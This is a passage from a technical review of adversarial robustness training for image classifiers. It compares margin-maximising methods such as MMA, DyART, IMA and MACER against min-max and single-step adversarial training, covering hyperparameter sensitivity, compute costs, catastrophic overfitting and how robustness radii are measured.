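The MMA paper describes the hard-margin SVM as maximising the minimum radius and MMA as maximising the sum, and notes that the gradient formula also works for the minimum. For networks, it suggests maximising the smallest radius among the correctly classified examples minus the ordinary loss on the misclassified ones, but leaves testing this to future work. One obstacle is that only the example with the smallest radius would contribute to the first term, so most of the computationally intensive searches would have no effect on the weights, and a single mislabelled example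 could dominate training.

### Estimating the radius from the slope at the image

MMA needs an attack for every example at every step. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, had earlier avoided attacks altogether by treating the network as linear around each image. The distance to the boundary between the true class y and another class i is then approximately

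$$\tilde d_i(x) = \frac{f_y(x)-f_i(x)}{\|\nabla_x f_y(x)-\nabla_x f_i(x)\|_*}$$

Like the earlier gradient formula, this estimate can be very inaccurate if the slope changes on the way to the boundary. Their loss is max{0, γ − d̃ᵢ(x)}. They either sum it over the other classes or use only the class with the largest loss. A misclassified example has a negative distance, so minimizing this loss also pushes it back across the boundary. They can also apply the loss to a hidden layer by measuring distance in that layer's outputs.

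A shortcut in training causes another problem. Differentiating the ratio exactly requires second derivatives, which take a lot of memory, so Elsayed and colleagues treat the denominator as a constant when they update the weights. They found that this made little difference to accuracy on MNIST. But doubling all the scores changes neither the radius of any example nor the full ratio, whereas with the denominator held constant, the update pushes the scores up even when this adds no robustness. The exact gradient of the radius avoids this flaw because it uses the score margin on the boundary, which is zero and stays zero when the scores are doubled.

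The method adds about 20% to 60% to ordinary training time. In tests against one-step and repeated gradient-sign attacks, it beat ordinary training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With a one-step attack of size 0.1 on ImageNet, accuracy rose from 33% to 44%. It also helped with wrong labels. When Elsayed and colleagues randomly changed 80% of the MNIST labels, a network trained with the ℓ2 version still reached 96.4% test accuracy, compared with 93.9% for cross-entropy. Unlike the label results, the robustness results depend on the strength of the attack, and later tests with stronger attacks were much less favourable.

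### Following the gradient of the radius: DyART

Xu and colleagues use the gradient formula to ask what a training update does to each radius. If the weights move in the direction θ′, the boundary moves away from an example at the speed

$$s = \frac{\nabla_\theta m(\hat x)\cdot\theta'}{\|\nabla_x m(\hat x)\|_*}$$

where x̂ is the closest boundary point. A negative speed means that the example is losing robustness.

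They measured these speeds for one update of min-max training at 8/255 on a batch of CIFAR-10 images, using a non-robust network and a partly robust one. Among the correctly classified images with a radius below 8/255, 28.8% had a negative speed in the non-robust network and 29.4% in the partly robust one. So the update moved the boundary closer to more than a quarter of the vulnerable images it was supposed to help. The next update may reverse a loss, so this doesn't show that the same images lose radius over a whole run. The tracking experiment with 500 images is better evidence of that.

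Their method, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), adds a cost for small radii to ordinary cross-entropy:

$$h(r) = \begin{cases}\tfrac{1}{\alpha}e^{-\alpha r} & r < r_0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The cost falls as the radius grows, most steeply at small radii, so an update that reduces the total cost is less likely to shrink the smallest radii. This preference is slight with the published settings for CIFAR-10 (α = 3, r₀ = 16/255). The slope of the cost is −1 at a radius of zero and −0.83 just below the cutoff, so the most vulnerable example gets only 1.2 times the weight of the least vulnerable one still included. For Tiny ImageNet (α = 5, r₀ = 32/255), the ratio is 1.9. Most of the prioritising comes from the cutoff, which MMA also has.

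DyART's more substantial change is to keep the denominator of the gradient formula. To find x̂, it adapts the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which repeatedly steps to a linear approximation of the boundary while staying close to the original image. Standard FAB compares the true class with every other class, so its computation grows with the number of classes. DyART avoids this by using a soft boundary. It multiplies the scores by 5 inside the exponentials and divides the logarithm by 5, so with ten classes the soft and true margins differ by at most 0.44, compared with 2.2 in MMA. Because the radius loss covers only examples on the correct side of the soft boundary, training starts with ten epochs of ordinary cross-entropy.

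In the single-update test on the non-robust network, DyART roughly halved the share of negative speeds among images with a radius below 4/255, from 29.2% to 15.3%. Xu and colleagues then trained a large network on CIFAR-10 with each of several methods, tuned every method for accuracy at 8/255 and tested the results with AutoAttack. The table gives some of the accuracies in percent:

| Method | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
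|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max training | 85.65 | 71.24 | 53.20 | 32.94 | 16.12 |
| TRADES | 82.92 | 70.68 | 54.28 | 36.65 | 21.59 |
| MMA | 83.22 | 64.42 | 44.02 | 26.45 | 13.78 |
| DyART | 85.55 | 71.73 | 54.69 | 35.74 | 20.79 |

DyART has 1.5 points more robust accuracy than min-max training at 8/255 and 4.7 points more at 16/255, with nearly the same clean accuracy. TRADES is slightly more robust at the two largest perturbation sizes, but its clean accuracy is 2.6 points lower. MMA does worse than min-max training in every column. Enlarging radii can match or slightly beat training with a fixed budget, but the result seems to depend heavily on how a method computes the radii.

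### Which parts of these methods matter

Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, tried to find out which parts of DyART make it robust. They started from the loss of Elsayed and colleagues, applied only to the input and only to the highest-scoring wrong class, and added parts of DyART to it. All the networks were VGG-16s trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255.

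They tested with AutoAttack and with APGD-CE, one of its four components. APGD-CE is an improved version of PGD that follows the gradient of cross-entropy. For each variant, the table shows the network that did best against APGD-CE. "Weight" is the factor that multiplies the radius term.

| Variant | Clean | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.24 | 0 | 0 |
| First-order loss | 87.35 | 14.29 | 0 |
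| With initial ordinary training | 86.44 | 27.64 | 0 |
| With initial ordinary training and exponential cost, weight 25 | 85.15 | 26.78 | 0 |
| The same, weight 1,000 | 83.60 | 49.26 | 0.13 |
| First-order loss with FAB distances | 85.24 | 5.40 | 0 |
| With FAB distances and soft boundary | 85.26 | 25.70 | 0 |
| DyART | 72.81 | 33.52 | 33.24 |

Brooks and colleagues conclude that starting with ordinary training and penalising small radii more heavily both help. They also conclude that an accurate gradient of the radius helps greatly, but that more accurate distances do not necessarily help.

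Only the conclusion about the gradient is supported by AutoAttack results. The others rest on APGD-CE, and the results in the last column cast doubt on them. The variant with an exponential cost and a weight of 1,000 kept 49% accuracy against APGD-CE but only 0.13% against the full set of attacks. The full set therefore succeeded on nearly all the images that APGD-CE failed on, which is the usual sign of gradient masking. The frozen denominator is a plausible cause, because it favours large scores, and very large scores can make the gradient of cross-entropy too small for an attack to follow.

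The evidence for the exponential cost is weak even if we accept APGD-CE. With the weight held at 25, adding the exponential cost lowered accuracy from 27.6% to 26.8%. Accuracy improved when the weight rose to 1,000, but the experiment did not include the original cost at a comparable weight. Since the exponential cost is almost a straight line over the relevant range, the larger weight is the more likely cause of the improvement.

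The conclusion about the gradient is more convincing, because DyART was the only variant with real robustness and the only one to use the gradient formula. But the comparison was not perfectly controlled, because no variant removed only the gradient formula and kept the rest of DyART. DyART's clean accuracy was also 16 points below that of ordinary training. The study included no min-max-trained VGG-16, so we don't know whether a fixed budget would have done better on this network.

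### Letting each radius grow gradually

MMA jumps straight to the boundary along the direction that PGD suggests. *Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) describes a more cautious method. It stores an estimated radius E for each example, starting near zero, and updates it after every epoch:

1. Run PGD with E as the budget and check the prediction after each step.
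2. If the network is right at every step, increase E by a fixed amount.
3. If the prediction changes between two steps, use bisection to find the boundary between them. Replace E by the average of its old value and the distance to this boundary point.
4. Keep E between zero and a chosen maximum.

The update can be written as

$$E \leftarrow \begin{cases}E+\Delta & \text{if PGD finds no error}\\[2pt] \tfrac12\big(E+\|\hat x-x\|\big) & \text{if it finds a boundary point } \hat x\end{cases}$$

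The network trains on the unaltered images and any boundary points the search has found. If E is 0.30 and the search finds the boundary at a distance of 0.20, the new value of E is 0.25.

The method is meant to grow a ball around each example until it meets a ball from another class. The paper argues that the boundary then settles between them. If perturbed examples from both classes lie at the same boundary points, their combined cross-entropy is lowest when the classifier gives the two classes equal probability there, so moving the boundary either way would increase the loss.

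The argument holds only if the perturbed examples on the boundary have the same distribution for both classes, which imbalanced data can prevent. In the threshold example, one negative and nine positives would each have a perturbed copy at 0.5. Their combined loss is lowest when the classifier gives the positive class a probability of 90% there, so training pushes the boundary away from the middle, towards the negative.

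On CIFAR-10, the paper reports these accuracies under a 100-step ℓ2 PGD attack:

| Method | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMA | 88.2 | 65.8 | 39.8 | 20.5 |
| MMA, d_max = 1 | 88.0 | 66.2 | 37.8 | 15.6 |
| MMA, d_max = 2 | 84.2 | 66.0 | 46.1 | 28.6 |
| MMA, d_max = 3 | 82.1 | 64.3 | 47.6 | 33.5 |
| Min-max training, budget 1 | 83.3 | 66.7 | 46.1 | 26.2 |

The main comparison uses MMA with d_max set to 1, and IMA performs better at the larger attack sizes. With d_max at 2 or 3, MMA performs better at those sizes, but its clean accuracy falls by 4 to 6 points. Neither method is clearly better, since they balance clean accuracy and robustness differently. Raising IMA's maximum radius from 1 to 3 lowers its clean accuracy by only 1.3 points, so IMA is less sensitive to this setting than MMA.

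The paper also argues that MMA overestimates radii. In an experiment on lung scans, MMA estimated an ℓ2 radius above 30 for about a sixth of the training images, yet the network misclassified every test image under attacks of that size. The comparison mixes training and test images, but a gap this large is hard to explain by overfitting alone. The paper attributes the error to MMA not accounting for the balance between classes. A simpler explanation is that MMA searches along a single line, so it overestimates the radius whenever PGD produces a poor direction.

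### Maximising a certified radius

All the methods so far rely on estimates of the radius that a better attack could show to be too large. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) instead maximises a lower bound on the radius that holds against any attack. It uses randomised smoothing, which turns any classifier into a new one that runs the original on many copies of the input, each with random Gaussian noise added, and predicts the most frequent answer.

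If the correct class wins with probability p₁ under noise of standard deviation σ, and the runner-up has probability p₂, the smoothed classifier's ℓ2 radius is at least

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25, probabilities of 90% and 10% give a certified radius of 0.32, while 99% and 1% give 0.58. The formula holds for networks of any size or design. In practice the probabilities are estimated from random samples, so the certificate holds only with high probability.

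Training on this formula raises two difficulties. Counting votes gives no useful gradient, so MACER averages the network's class probabilities over the noisy copies instead. Also, Φ⁻¹ becomes extremely steep near 0 and 1, which can make the gradients explode. A cap solves this, and the loss for a correctly classified example becomes

$$-\log p_1 + \lambda\max\Big\{0,\;\frac{\sigma\gamma}{2}-\text{certified radius}\Big\}$$

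Misclassified examples contribute only the first term, with the true class's probability in place of p₁. The loss has almost the same structure as MMA's, with σγ/2 replacing d_max. For σ = 0.25 and the recommended γ = 8, the cap is a radius of 1. Training uses 16 noisy copies of each image on CIFAR-10 and 2 on ImageNet, and needs no inner attack.

Zhai and colleagues compare MACER with ordinary training on noisy images and with SmoothAdv, which applies adversarial training to the smoothed classifier. The table gives the average certified radius on CIFAR-10 test images, counting errors as zero, with the accuracy on unaltered images in brackets:

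| Noise σ | Noisy images only | SmoothAdv | MACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.416 (75%) | 0.538 (74%) | 0.556 (81%) |
| 0.50 | 0.491 (65%) | 0.709 (50%) | 0.726 (66%) |
| 1.00 | 0.458 (47%) | 0.787 (45%) | 0.792 (45%) |

MACER's lead over SmoothAdv in average radius is at most about 3%, but at the two lower noise levels it also has much better clean accuracy. However, SmoothAdv certifies more images at some settings, such as 47% compared with MACER's 43% at a radius of 0.75 with σ = 0.25.

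MACER also trained faster than SmoothAdv, taking 62 hours instead of 83 on CIFAR-10 and 118 instead of 193 on ImageNet. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) reports that MACER increases the average certified radius by 10–20% over plain noisy training but takes more than ten times as much computation to train. In the MACER paper's own tests at σ = 0.25, the increase was 34% on CIFAR-10 for 47 times the training time, and 16% on ImageNet for about twice the time.

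The noise level σ now has to be chosen in advance, much like a perturbation budget, and choosing it by average radius is risky. MACER's network with σ = 1 has the largest average radius in the table, 0.792 against 0.556 for σ = 0.25. But it misclassifies 55% of the unaltered test images, while the network with σ = 0.25 misclassifies 19%.

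## Setting the hyperparameters and counting the compute

MACER requires choosing a noise level in advance, much like a perturbation budget, and most other methods that enlarge the radius have a similar setting. Only the methods for linear models have no such setting. Every method also requires choosing a norm and a family of classifiers. The table lists the remaining choices.

| Method | Setting that fixes a perturbation size | Other settings |
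|---|---|---|
| Convex program, linear model | none | none |
| Ordinary training with the matching optimiser, linear model | none | step size, stopping time |
| Small penalty on the weights, linear model | none | penalty coefficient λ |
| Min-max training | budget ε | number and size of attack steps |
| TRADES | budget ε | coefficient of the penalty, attack steps |
| MMA | threshold d_max | starting radius, attack steps, bisection rounds, search limit, weight of the loss on unaltered images |
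| DyART | cutoff r₀ | slope α, weight of the radius term, softness of the boundary, length of the initial ordinary training |
| MACER | noise level σ, cap γ | weight of the radius term, number of noisy copies |

Maximising the radius is supposed to leave less to tune and to save the computation spent searching for the right perturbation budget. The table shows that MMA and DyART have more settings than min-max training, so the first claim looks doubtful for neural networks. They could still be easier to use if their results depend less on those settings.

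### A small coefficient in linear models and in TRADES

The claim is largely true for linear models. In Faghri and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training reached the largest radius only when its budget equaled that radius, but any small enough penalty coefficient worked.

A coefficient is easier to set than a budget because the right direction is known. Lowering λ moves the solution towards the largest radius, whereas raising ε helps only up to ε* and can then do harm. But "small enough" can be very small. Take the earlier threshold example, with one negative at 0 and nine positives at 1, and minimise the average logistic loss plus λ|w|. Setting the derivatives to zero gives these scores:

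$$f(0) = -\log\Big(\frac{1}{10\lambda}-1\Big),\qquad f(1)=\log\Big(\frac{9}{10\lambda}-1\Big)$$

The threshold is where the straight line between these two scores crosses zero. The largest possible radius is 0.5.

| λ | Training radius |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 0.001 | 0.40 |
| 0.0001 | 0.43 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.46 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.47 |

With the hinge loss, every λ between 0 and 0.1 gives exactly 0.5, so the coefficient needs almost no tuning. With the logistic loss, the limit comes from numerical precision.

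This doesn't carry over to the deep network on which Faghri and colleagues tested TRADES, where a smaller coefficient made robustness worse. TRADES minimises the average of

$$L(f(x),y)+c\,\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the perturbation changes the predicted class probabilities. Robustness fell as the coefficient c shrank, even with the best training budget.

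The experiment is not a fair test of the linear theorem, because the TRADES penalty contains ε. If ε is below ε* and the network can rescale its scores, both terms can approach zero for any positive c. A perfect optimiser would then reach a training radius above ε, but it would not need to reach ε*. Real training stops long before that limit, and with a tiny c it is almost the same as ordinary training, which doesn't produce robust networks. In practice, TRADES therefore needs both ε and c tuned, and c should not simply be made as small as possible.

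### How sensitive MMA and min-max training are

Ding and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on tuning for neural networks. They trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 using min-max training with eight ℓ∞ budgets and MMA with three values of d_max. An image counted as robust only if the network withstood 320 PGD attacks, 310 of which were designed to fool other networks. The table gives accuracies in percent and all sizes in units of 1/255.

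| Training | Clean | Attack of 8 | Attack of 16 | Attack of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max, ε = 8 | 85.1 | 46.5 | 12.3 | 1.6 |
| Min-max, ε = 12 | 77.9 | 48.2 | 18.7 | 4.1 |
| Min-max, ε = 16 | 68.9 | 46.1 | 22.7 | 7.0 |
| Min-max, ε = 24 | 10.9 | 10.3 | 10.0 | 9.7 |
| Min-max, ε raised gradually to 16 | 70.7 | 47.0 | 21.7 | 6.5 |
| Min-max, ε raised gradually to 24 | 58.4 | 41.1 | 23.8 | 9.7 |
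| MMA, d_max = 12 | 88.6 | 43.4 | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| MMA, d_max = 20 | 86.6 | 46.9 | 16.6 | 3.3 |
| MMA, d_max = 32 | 84.4 | 47.2 | 18.9 | 4.8 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 52.9 | 18.2 | 3.6 |

Doubling the min-max budget ε from 8 to 16 lowers clean accuracy by 16 points, and at 24 the network does little better than guessing. For MMA, raising d_max from 12 to 32 lowers clean accuracy by only 4 points. Setting d_max too high therefore reduces clean accuracy much less than setting ε too high.

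Raising ε gradually prevents the collapse at 24 but doesn't remove the sensitivity. The resulting network's clean accuracy is 26 points lower than that of MMA with d_max at 32, and it is also less robust at 8/255. It is more robust at 16/255 and 24/255, as expected from its training budget.

On MNIST, the gradual schedule was enough by itself. Ordinary min-max training with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.45 failed, reaching only 11.4% clean accuracy, while the gradual version reached 98.9% and kept 87.3% under attacks of size 0.4. MMA with d_max set to 0.45 reached 99.0% clean accuracy and 85.2% under the same attacks. Ding and colleagues suspect that MNIST is easy enough for one schedule to suit every image.

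MMA's stability also means that d_max gives little control. No value in the table makes MMA as robust at 16/255 as min-max training with a budget of 16, and a user who cares about large perturbations may accept min-max training's lower clean accuracy. At 8/255, raising d_max from 12 to 20 adds 3.5 points, but the difference between 20 and 32 is no larger than the difference between random seeds. The two MMA networks trained with d_max at 32 scored 47.2% and 46.0% at 8/255, and the second score is below those of both networks trained with d_max at 20.

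MMA has modest advantages over min-max training with a well-chosen budget. Compared with a budget of 12, MMA with d_max at 32 has nearly the same robust accuracy at 8/255 and 16/255 but 6.5 points more clean accuracy. Compared with a budget of 8, it has similar clean accuracy and is more robust at 16/255. TRADES beats MMA at 8/255 by almost 6 points with similar clean accuracy, but the comparison is not fully controlled because Ding and colleagues downloaded the TRADES network instead of training it themselves. In their ℓ2 experiments, min-max training with a carefully chosen budget of 1.0 gave a balance between clean accuracy and robustness similar to MMA's.

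Another way to avoid choosing a single budget is to train networks at several budgets and combine their predictions by vote. Ding and colleagues did this with the five ordinary min-max networks whose budgets ranged from 4 to 20. The ensemble's accuracy was 87.4% on clean inputs, 47.0% at 8/255 and 15.1% at 16/255, close to that of MMA with d_max at 20. But this method requires training five networks and running all five on every new input.

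### The settings behind a radius method

Besides tuning the weight of the loss on unaltered images, Ding and colleagues tried four learning rates and a longer training schedule before settling on MMA's CIFAR-10 setup. The same weight also worked in their other experiments, which is some evidence that it doesn't need retuning for each dataset.

DyART's reported results also depend on tuning. Brooks and colleagues copied its α, cutoff, weight and boundary softness from the original paper, but still tried 15 combinations of learning rate and batch size. Each trial had 25 epochs of ordinary training and only 3 of DyART, because longer trials would have taken too much computation. They then retrained the best ten with 200 epochs of DyART. A setting that looks good after 3 epochs may not be the best after 200, so this search could have missed better settings.

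For the simpler first-order loss, they searched over three learning rates, three batch sizes and four weights for the radius term, which makes 36 combinations. The best weight was 25, the largest they tried, which suggests the range was too narrow. They later saw a gain with a weight of 1,000, but it almost vanished under AutoAttack, so tuning a radius method against a weak attack can lead to choosing a network that only appears robust.

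Choosing the final network can also reintroduce a fixed budget. Brooks and colleagues stopped training based on accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 on 1,024 validation images. The DyART results from Xu and colleagues come from settings tuned for accuracy at 8/255. Neither training loss contains ε, but the chosen networks still depend on a fixed value of it. Monitoring the average estimated radius, as MMA does, avoids this, although using the average is still a choice about which examples matter.

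### Recent ways to choose a budget

Many recent papers still use the customary perturbation budget. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) uses 8/255 with ten PGD steps to match earlier work, and 128/255 for ℓ2. Others train at several budgets. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* trains separate networks at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 and repeats the experiments with three random seeds, which makes six adversarial training runs.

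Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, propose choosing the attack size separately for each dataset. Their method looks for the size at which attacks destroy 10% of an ordinary classifier's accuracy:

1. Train a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees that vote, without any defence.
2. Pick a trial size and use an exact solver to find the test inputs that an attack of this size can get misclassified.
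3. Compute the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys. If accuracy falls from 90% to 81%, the share is 10%.
4. Adjust the trial size and repeat until the share is close to 10%.

The resulting ℓ∞ sizes ranged from 0.00015 on a fraud dataset to 0.06 on a credit dataset, a factor of about 400, so a single standard value would have suited some of the datasets badly. The search can also use a smaller forest than the final one. With a tenth of the trees, it ran 10 to more than 1,000 times faster, although the trees had to be almost as deep as those in the final forest.

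The method replaces ε with a target share, but the size it finds depends on how fragile one undefended classifier is, which can vary a lot. In the next experiment, Gerlach and colleagues trained new random forests and attacked them at the chosen sizes. Accuracy on the fraud data fell from 77% to 10%, a relative loss of 87% instead of the intended 10%. On the census dataset Adult, it fell only from 85% to 84%. The largest training radius doesn't have this problem, because it depends on the data and the family of classifiers rather than on one trained model.

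The method also sets the perturbation size only for testing. Gerlach and colleagues tuned the training budget separately, along with the other hyperparameters, so they still had to search over budgets.

*Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) instead adjusts ε during training. Its method is designed for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which updates only a small part of a pretrained model. It perturbs the model's numerical representation of the input with a single gradient step. If the perturbed input has a lower loss than the original, the step has probably overshot, so the method repeatedly divides ε by ten until the loss is higher than the original's. This keeps the attack effective but doesn't determine how large a perturbation the model should withstand, and the starting value of ε still comes from trial and error.

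### Counting passes through the network

A forward pass runs an input through the network to get the loss, and a backward pass computes the gradients. Most of the computation in training goes into these passes, so counting them gives a rough comparison that doesn't depend on the hardware.

| Training method | Forward-backward passes per image and update |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 |
| Min-max, one attack step | 2 |
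| Min-max, ten attack steps | 11 |
| Min-max, ten attack steps, five budgets | 55 |
| MMA | 12, plus about 11 forward passes |
| MACER with 16 noisy copies | 16 |

Ten-step PGD takes 11 full (forward and backward) passes, ten for the attack and one for the update. MMA takes 12, because its update uses both the unaltered and the perturbed image. It also takes 11 forward passes, one to separate the right predictions from the wrong ones and ten for the bisection. A backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so these 11 are equivalent to nearly 4 full passes, and the total for MMA is about 16. This is an upper limit, because misclassified images skip the attack and images with a large enough radius skip the perturbed-image part of the update.

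Ding and colleagues trained each CIFAR-10 network for 50,000 updates on batches of 128 images. At that length, ordinary training takes 6.4 million single-image passes through the network, ten-step PGD takes 70 million, and MMA takes about 100 million. Repeating the PGD training for five perturbation budgets takes 352 million, as would five rounds of the bisection search for ε*.

MMA therefore saves computation only if it replaces a search. Someone who knows that the test budget is 8/255 can run min-max training once at that budget, which takes about 30% less computation than MMA and gives similar accuracy at 8/255. Someone who would otherwise train at five budgets saves about 70% by running MMA once. Trying three values of d_max with MMA takes about 47 passes, which eliminates most of that saving.

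Pass counts don't include the length of training. By pass count, MACER should take 16 times as much computation as training on single noisy images, because it uses 16 noisy copies of each image. But Zhai and colleagues measured a 47-fold difference in time on CIFAR-10. The extra factor of three probably comes from longer training.

They also leave out the testing that a search requires. In the decision tree experiments, the two most efficient robust training methods took a few seconds at most, but exact verification took 10 to 100 times longer than training. Gerlach and colleagues had to verify every candidate during the search, which limited how many settings they could try. Another training method, Treant, took 2,905 seconds on a dataset of 351 examples, while the fastest robust method took 0.28 seconds.

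### Single-step adversarial training

The strongest objection to the compute argument is that min-max training no longer needs ten attack steps. With one step it takes 2 passes, so a sweep of five budgets takes 10 passes, fewer than a single run of MMA.

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty training methods, most of them single-step, using the same network and schedule on each dataset. The table shows some of its CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs. Accuracies are percentages averaged over three random seeds, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

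| Method | Clean | AutoAttack | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training with weight averaging | 82.4 | 50.5 ± 0.2 | 7,027 |
| PGD training | 85.4 | 44.3 ± 0.1 | 6,954 |
| NuAT | 81.0 | 50.1 ± 0.2 | 2,937 |
| LIET | 80.7 | 50.0 ± 0.2 | 2,605 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.5 | 48.6 ± 0.4 | 1,824 |
| FGSM-RS | 77.7 | 43.1 ± 5.3 | 1,902 |
| ELLE | 77.8 | 32.5 ± 25.3 | 2,943 |

Weight averaging keeps a running average of the network's weights during training and uses the average as the final network. It adds almost no time and raises PGD training's accuracy under AutoAttack by 6 points. Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. On CIFAR-10, single-step methods surpass PGD training only when it doesn't use weight averaging, but LIET comes within half a point of PGD training with weight averaging in 37% of the time. On Tiny ImageNet, LIET roughly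 matches PGD training with weight averaging (19.9% against 19.8%) in 40% of the time.

The measured saving in time is smaller than the saving in passes. If PGD takes ten steps, it should need 5.5 times as long as a one-step method, but it took less than four times as long as the fastest one in the table. Part of each run, such as loading and validating data, probably takes the same time whatever the attack. Some "fast" methods save no time. GradAlign, which penalises changes in the gradient near each image, took 35,944 seconds on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 28,575 for PGD training. Others need much more memory. FGSM-PGI used 18.6 GB on the same dataset, while PGD training used 4.5 GB.

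#### Catastrophic overfitting

The large standard deviations for FGSM-RS and ELLE point to the main weakness of single-step training, catastrophic overfitting. Within a few epochs, accuracy under multi-step attacks drops to almost zero, while accuracy under the single-step attack used in training rises, sometimes above clean accuracy. Clean accuracy stays high, so someone who monitors only clean and single-step accuracy will miss the failure.

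*SORA*, a 2026 paper on preventing this collapse, examines a collapsed network trained at 8/255. Along the direction of the single-step attack, the network's accuracy is high for perturbations of 6/255 but drops sharply at 2/255. The network has learned to classify images correctly under perturbations of about the size it saw in training, but it now makes errors on smaller ones. The affected images therefore have a tiny robustness radius, even though the network classifies them correctly at a larger distance. This can happen with a fixed budget because single-step training checks only one distance along the attack direction. MMA looks for the point where the prediction first changes, although a poor search could also miss a narrow region of errors.

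The proposed remedy, also called SORA, changes the size of the attack step according to how curved the loss is. Let g be the gradient before the step and g′ the gradient after it. The method keeps a running average v of the ratio

$$\frac{\mathrm{sign}(g)\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

which equals 1 if the gradient has not changed. The largest step for the next batch is then

$$\alpha=\min\Big(2\varepsilon,\;\frac{0.02}{1-v}\Big)$$

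or 2ε if v is 1 or more. For example, if v is 0.5, the slope has halved, and the formula puts the peak of the loss at a step of 0.04, or about 10/255. Each pixel then moves by a random amount between zero and that limit. Training computes both gradients anyway, so the adjustment adds almost no computation.

On CIFAR-10, the formula nearly always gave the largest allowed step, so the adjustment had little effect. It made a large difference on PathMNIST, a set of medical images whose classes lie closer together. With a budget of 8/255, SORA reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 35.5% under AutoAttack, compared with 1.9% under AutoAttack for two earlier methods, N-FGSM and AAER. Without the adjustment, SORA's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45.6% to 17.2%. Removing only the random variation between pixels barely changed this accuracy.

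*SORA* reports that a hyperparameter search for the earlier methods found either no setting that worked well on PathMNIST or settings that made results much worse on datasets such as CIFAR-10. It argues that many fast methods require a lot of hidden tuning, because users have to search for settings that avoid the collapse on each new dataset. SORA kept its own settings fixed across six datasets and four types of network. This removes the need to tune the attack, but users still have to choose the budget ε.

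#### What a sweep costs with single-step training

Based on Pan and Yao's times, five runs of FGSM-RS-CS would take 9,120 seconds, and five runs of LIET about 13,000. One MMA run would take about 10,000 seconds on the same hardware, if the ratio of its time to that of PGD training matches the ratio of their pass counts. Sweeping five budgets with a single-step method would therefore take roughly as long as one MMA run, and it would produce five networks with different balances between clean accuracy and robustness.

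The comparison assumes that all five runs succeed. Collapse is more likely at large budgets, because a large fixed step leaves more room for errors between the original image and the perturbed one. A sweep therefore needs a multi-step attack on validation images during every run. *SORA* also describes a warning signal that needs no extra passes, the cosine similarity between the gradients before and after the attack step. In one CIFAR-10 run, the similarity began to fall about 50 batches before the single-step and multi-step accuracies visibly separated.

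Unstable methods also need repeated runs. With three seeds at each of five budgets, FGSM-RS-CS would take 27,360 seconds, nearly four times as long as one run of PGD training.

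## Testing the trained classifier: measured radius and performance on new data

Training does not give a reliable value for the classifier's radius on the training images. MMA and DyART estimate radii during training, but their short searches can miss closer errors. The trained classifier therefore needs a separate test, first on the training images, whose radii the method tried to enlarge, and then on new images.

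### Measuring the radius

For a linear classifier, we divide each training example's score margin by the dual norm of the weights, and the smallest result is the training radius. For a neural network, we can usually find only upper and lower bounds on this radius, because exact methods work only for small networks.

A minimum-norm attack gives the upper bound. It looks for the smallest change that makes some wrong class score at least as high as the true one, while keeping every pixel in its valid range:

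$$\min_{x'}\;\|x'-x\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{i\ne y} f_i(x')\ge f_y(x'),\qquad x'\in[0,1]^d$$

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, describe two common approaches. Penalty methods add the constraint to the objective, but may return a point that causes no error. Iterative linearisation, which FAB uses, replaces the decision boundary with a flat approximation at each step. Their own method, PWCF, uses a general-purpose solver that also reports how close it is to a stationary point. They compared the radii that FAB and PWCF found for 88 CIFAR-10 images:

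| Norm | FAB, mean | PWCF, mean | FAB, median | PWCF, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13.92 | 12.02 | 10.50 | 7.29 |
| ℓ2 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.0298 | 0.0298 | 0.0245 | 0.0252 |

These values are upper bounds on the true radii, so FAB's median ℓ1 radius is at least 44% too large. The methods nearly agree in the other two norms. It is best to run both and keep the smaller value for each image, which is still a valid upper bound.

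Stopping an attack too early also inflates the estimated radius. AutoAttack stops FAB and APGD after 100 steps by default. When Liang and colleagues allowed up to 500 steps on CIFAR-10, the attacks often found their best solution after step 100, at a different step for each image.

They also checked PWCF's radii with fixed-budget attacks on 60 images. If a measured radius is right, no attack should succeed at 0.8 times that size, and a good attack should always succeed at 1.2 times. In the ℓ8 norm, which lies between ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the smaller attack failed on 93% of the images and the larger one on 1%. About 7% of the radii were therefore at least a quarter too large. In the ℓ1.5 norm, the larger attack failed on 13% of the images, even though PWCF had found a smaller perturbation that fooled the network on each of them.

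A certificate gives the lower bound. If L is the fastest that the score margin m can change per unit of perturbation, then

$$r(x,y)\;\ge\;\frac{m(x)}{L}$$

For a linear classifier, L is the dual norm of the weights and the bound is exact. In the earlier example with the score 1 − 10 max(0, x − 0.1), L is 10, so the certified radius at zero is 0.1. This is below the true radius of 0.2, whereas the gradient formula gave an infinite radius.

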